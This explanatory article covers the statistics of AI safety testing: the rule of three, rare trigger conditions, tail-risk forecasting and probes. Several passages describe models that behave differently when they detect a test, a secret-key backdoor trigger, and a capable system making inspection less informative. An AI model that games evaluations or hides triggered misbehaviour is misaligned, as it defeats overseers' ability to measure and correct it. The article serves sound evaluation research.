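A system that passes all 5,000 items of a random test may still fail on some fraction q of such items, because a system with failure rate q passes m independent items in a row with probability (1 − q)ᵐ. To find how large q could be, the tester finds the value that gives a perfect record only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − q)ᵐ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives −m ln(1 − q) = ln 20, or about 3. When q is small, −ln(1 − q) is almost equal to q, so q is about 3/m. After m passes and no failures, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/m, a result known as the *rule of three*. For 5,000 passes, the limit is 6 in 10,000.

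Doctors have used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting a series of operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon with 100 such operations could still have a complication rate of 3%. Drug companies apply the same rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that an unobserved side effect can then look more common than it is if people read the limit as an estimate.

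Whether a failure rate of 6 in 10,000 is low enough depends on the use. A system that handles a million requests a day could fail 600 times a day at that rate. The limit also applies only to failures that the grader notices. If the grader misses half of them, the true failure rate after 5,000 passes could be as high as 12 in 10,000.

### Conditions the test never meets

Some failures occur only under a rare condition. Suppose a program adds correctly unless the answer ends in 0000, which happens once in 10,000 items. A test of 5,000 items has a 61% chance (0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰) of including no such answer. The tester would need about 30,000 items for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and more if the program got only some of these answers wrong.

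Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a system may also fail the same item only rarely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the likeliest next word, it gave harmful responses to 1.6% of them. When the researchers drew 10,000 random responses to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. Errors by the automated judge may explain part of the rise, since a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response to 63% of requests. Even so, passing an item once doesn't show that the system will always pass it.

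### Two systems with the same record

A self-driving car that never fails can produce the same perfect test record as one that behaves identically except that it fails on every trip in snow. If each test trip has a 1 in 10,000 chance of snow, a test of 5,000 trips will include no snow 61% of the time. The two cars' records will then be the same, and any method of analysing them must give both cars the same estimated failure rate.

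Suppose a customer lives where half of all trips are in snow. Car A's failure rate there is 0% and car B's is 50%. When the two cars' test records match, the tester can't tell which car is which. An estimate of 25% is then wrong by 25 points for both cars, and any other estimate is wrong by more than that for at least one of them. Since the records match 61% of the time, any method has an average error of at least 15 points for one of the cars.

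This is called a *two-point argument* because it compares two possibilities. In general, if the condition has probability ε on each of m test questions and δ in use, and raises the failure rate by L when it occurs, the average error for one of the systems is at least ½δL(1 − ε)ᵐ. This lower bound shrinks towards zero once m is much larger than 1/ε, because the test will then probably include the condition.

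Srivastava (2026) uses this argument in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* to claim that black-box testing, in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs, can be "statistically underdetermined". The published limit is half the one above because the proof is less direct, but both limits depend on the same quantities.

A tester who suspected a problem with snow would test the car in snow. Srivastava therefore also considers testers who choose each item after seeing the earlier results. If the items that trigger a failure are scattered at random among all possible items, earlier results don't help the tester find them, and the tester finds one within m questions with probability at most mε. But on average, triggers scattered this way are just as rare in use, so the system seldom fails in use either.

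Srivastava adds a secret key to make a trigger that is common in use but practically impossible for any tester to find. Whoever runs the system uses the key to attach a code to every real input, and the system misbehaves only when the code is valid. A tester without the key can't produce a valid code, assuming that certain mathematical functions are as hard to reverse as cryptographers believe. This setup describes deliberate sabotage better than an accident of training.

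### How far the argument reaches

Srivastava acknowledges that the proofs concern systems constructed to be worst cases and don't imply that typical trained models contain such hidden conditions. The proofs also mostly assume that the safe and unsafe systems behave identically whenever the condition is absent. Real faults often affect behaviour in other conditions too. For example, a car that can't drive in snow may also brake badly in heavy rain, which a tester could notice and investigate.

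*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reaches a similar result but maintains that testing is still informative. A pass narrows the possibilities to systems that behave acceptably on the test, though those systems may differ elsewhere. As a demonstration, Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to comply when a prompt openly described an evaluation and to behave differently when the prompt only implied one. Ordinary training was enough to produce this split, but because the split was intended, the experiment doesn't show how often it arises by accident.

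Kaur objects to the idea that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, and calculates how much a clean result should change a tester's mind. If a model's rate of harmful responses is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, which is strong evidence for that rate. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower one. A perfect record of this length is therefore good evidence against common failures on the kind of item tested, but poor evidence against rare ones.

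### More tests close only one gap

After a perfect record, the rule of three gives an upper bound, at 95% confidence, on the failure rate across all the items the generator could produce. Testing more items lowers that bound, but it doesn't make the generator's items any more like the ones the system will be given in use.

Suppose 5% of real use involves kinds of item that the generator never produces, and the rest is just like the test. The system might fail on all of that 5%, so its failure rate in use could be as high as 5.06% after 5,000 passes, and still as high as 5% after five million. In CoinRun, the original generator always put the coin at the end of the level, so tests on its levels could not show that the agents would run past the coin when it was moved.

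A generator that produces every kind of item can still produce them in the wrong proportions. If the tester runs 30,000 trips instead of 5,000, about three will be in snow. If the system passes all three, its failure rate in snow could still be as high as 63%, again at 95% confidence. A customer who drives in snow on half of all trips could then see failures on nearly a third of all trips. If the system instead passed 30,000 trips drawn from that customer's own driving, the upper bound on its failure rate for that customer would be about 1 in 10,000.

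### Systems that recognise a test

These calculations assume that a system treats a test item as it would treat the same item in use. This assumption failed for some Volkswagen diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a low-emission mode. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, argue that testers should expect the same problem with capable AI systems. The problem can arise even if a system has no intentions. In one experiment they cite, researchers tried to keep simulated organisms from reproducing too fast by measuring their reproduction rate during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to reproduce slowly in those episodes and quickly in all others.

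Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a company that runs 1,000 tests, releases the system only if it never fails, and then uses it 10,000 times. A system that fails on a random 1% of items would pass all the tests about once in 23,000 attempts. A system that recognises every test and fails only in use would always pass, so the company would learn nothing about how often it fails in use.

The result is much better if the system can't tell tests from use. Suppose its failure rate, p, is set to maximise the expected number of failures in use. A higher rate causes more failures after release but makes release less likely. The expected number is 10,000p × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is largest when p is 1/1,001. Even at that rate, the system fails at least one test 63% of the time, and if released it causes only about ten failures in 10,000 uses.

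Partial recognition can be almost as damaging as full recognition. Suppose some real items carry a sign that never appears in tests, while all other items look the same in both settings. A system that fails only on items with the sign will pass any number of tests. Now suppose the sign appears only in tests, and in most of them. An item without the sign is then probably real, but a system that fails on such items will also fail some tests, and running more tests makes detection more likely.

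These models are deliberately simple, and Kovařík and colleagues warn against treating their conclusions as facts about real systems. But the models do show why adding test items can be useless, and why a tester may gain more by removing the differences between test items and real ones.

### What adds information

A second item generator can expose failures that no number of items from the first would reveal, as Zhang and colleagues found with their logic puzzles. Someone who hasn't seen the first generator should write the second, because a person who has seen it might leave out the same conditions. The rule of three gives a rough idea of how many generators a tester needs. If a system passes long tests from m independently written generators, then at 95% confidence, up to about 3/m of the other generators that such testers might write could still expose a failure. For small m, the exact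 formula is 1 − 0.05^(1/m). The limit is about 45% for five generators and 5% for sixty. Testers with similar training tend to overlook similar things, so the real limits are probably higher.

Test items from real use address the mismatch more directly. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, suggest taking them from past usage or a small beta test. A random sample of these items contains each condition about as often as users meet it, including conditions the tester hasn't thought of. But future use may differ from past use, because people find new applications for a system and those trying to misuse it change their methods in response to what works.

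Even a representative sample can be too small to include the worst cases. Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast these from queries that haven't yet caused a failure:

1. The tester estimates the probability that each query produces the harmful behaviour, either by drawing many responses or by calculating the probability of a particular harmful response.
2. She converts each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and takes the ten highest scores.
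3. She plots these scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. For the most extreme queries, the points should lie close to a straight line.
4. She extends the line to estimate, for example, the riskiest query in 100,000 from a sample of 1,000.

In trials with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

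The method extrapolates to more queries of the same kind, and Jones and colleagues didn't test it on other kinds. It also relies on risk rising smoothly from ordinary queries to extreme ones. If a system fails only under a condition that none of the sampled queries meets, the probabilities for those queries won't reveal the failure.

Estimating small probabilities by sampling takes many responses. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) tries to predict how many responses a prompt will need before one is unsafe, with a lower limit that should hold for a chosen share of prompts, such as 90%. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by altering the model's internal activations so that harmful responses become more common, then weighting each response to correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original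 to produce a response, that response counts as a thousandth of one. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, where the ordinary method would need 10 to 20 times as many samples. They also found that harmless-looking changes in a request's wording could shift the probability of a harmful response by orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to another.

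A skilled search for failures can also provide as much evidence as thousands of random prompts. In an example by Kaur, a search finds a harmful response in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so a safe model is nine times as likely as an unsafe one to pass. A tester using random prompts to decide whether a model's harm rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000 would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to get equally strong evidence. The search's success rate on safe models matters as well, because if it were also 90%, finding nothing would provide no evidence of safety.

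Inspecting a system's internal computation could distinguish two systems with identical test records. Suppose a probe (a program that reads a model's activations) flags 90% of items on which a hidden condition is active and 10% of the others. If it flags 14% of items from real use, the condition is active on about (0.14 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 5% of them, by the calculation used earlier for the exposed fraction of a test. But the tester needs known examples to measure the probe's error rates, and she won't have any for a condition that nobody has noticed.

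Srivastava presents inspection as a way around the limits on black-box testing, but the proposed method also uses items from real use, which the black-box tester doesn't have. With about 740 of these items, a tester could run the system on them, count the failures, and estimate the failure rate to within five percentage points at 95% confidence, without inspection. Inspection has a clearer advantage when the tester can't recognise a failure from the output, or when the system behaves differently under test. Kovařík and colleagues caution that a sufficiently capable system might also learn to make inspection less informative, although they think this may be harder than passing an ordinary benchmark.
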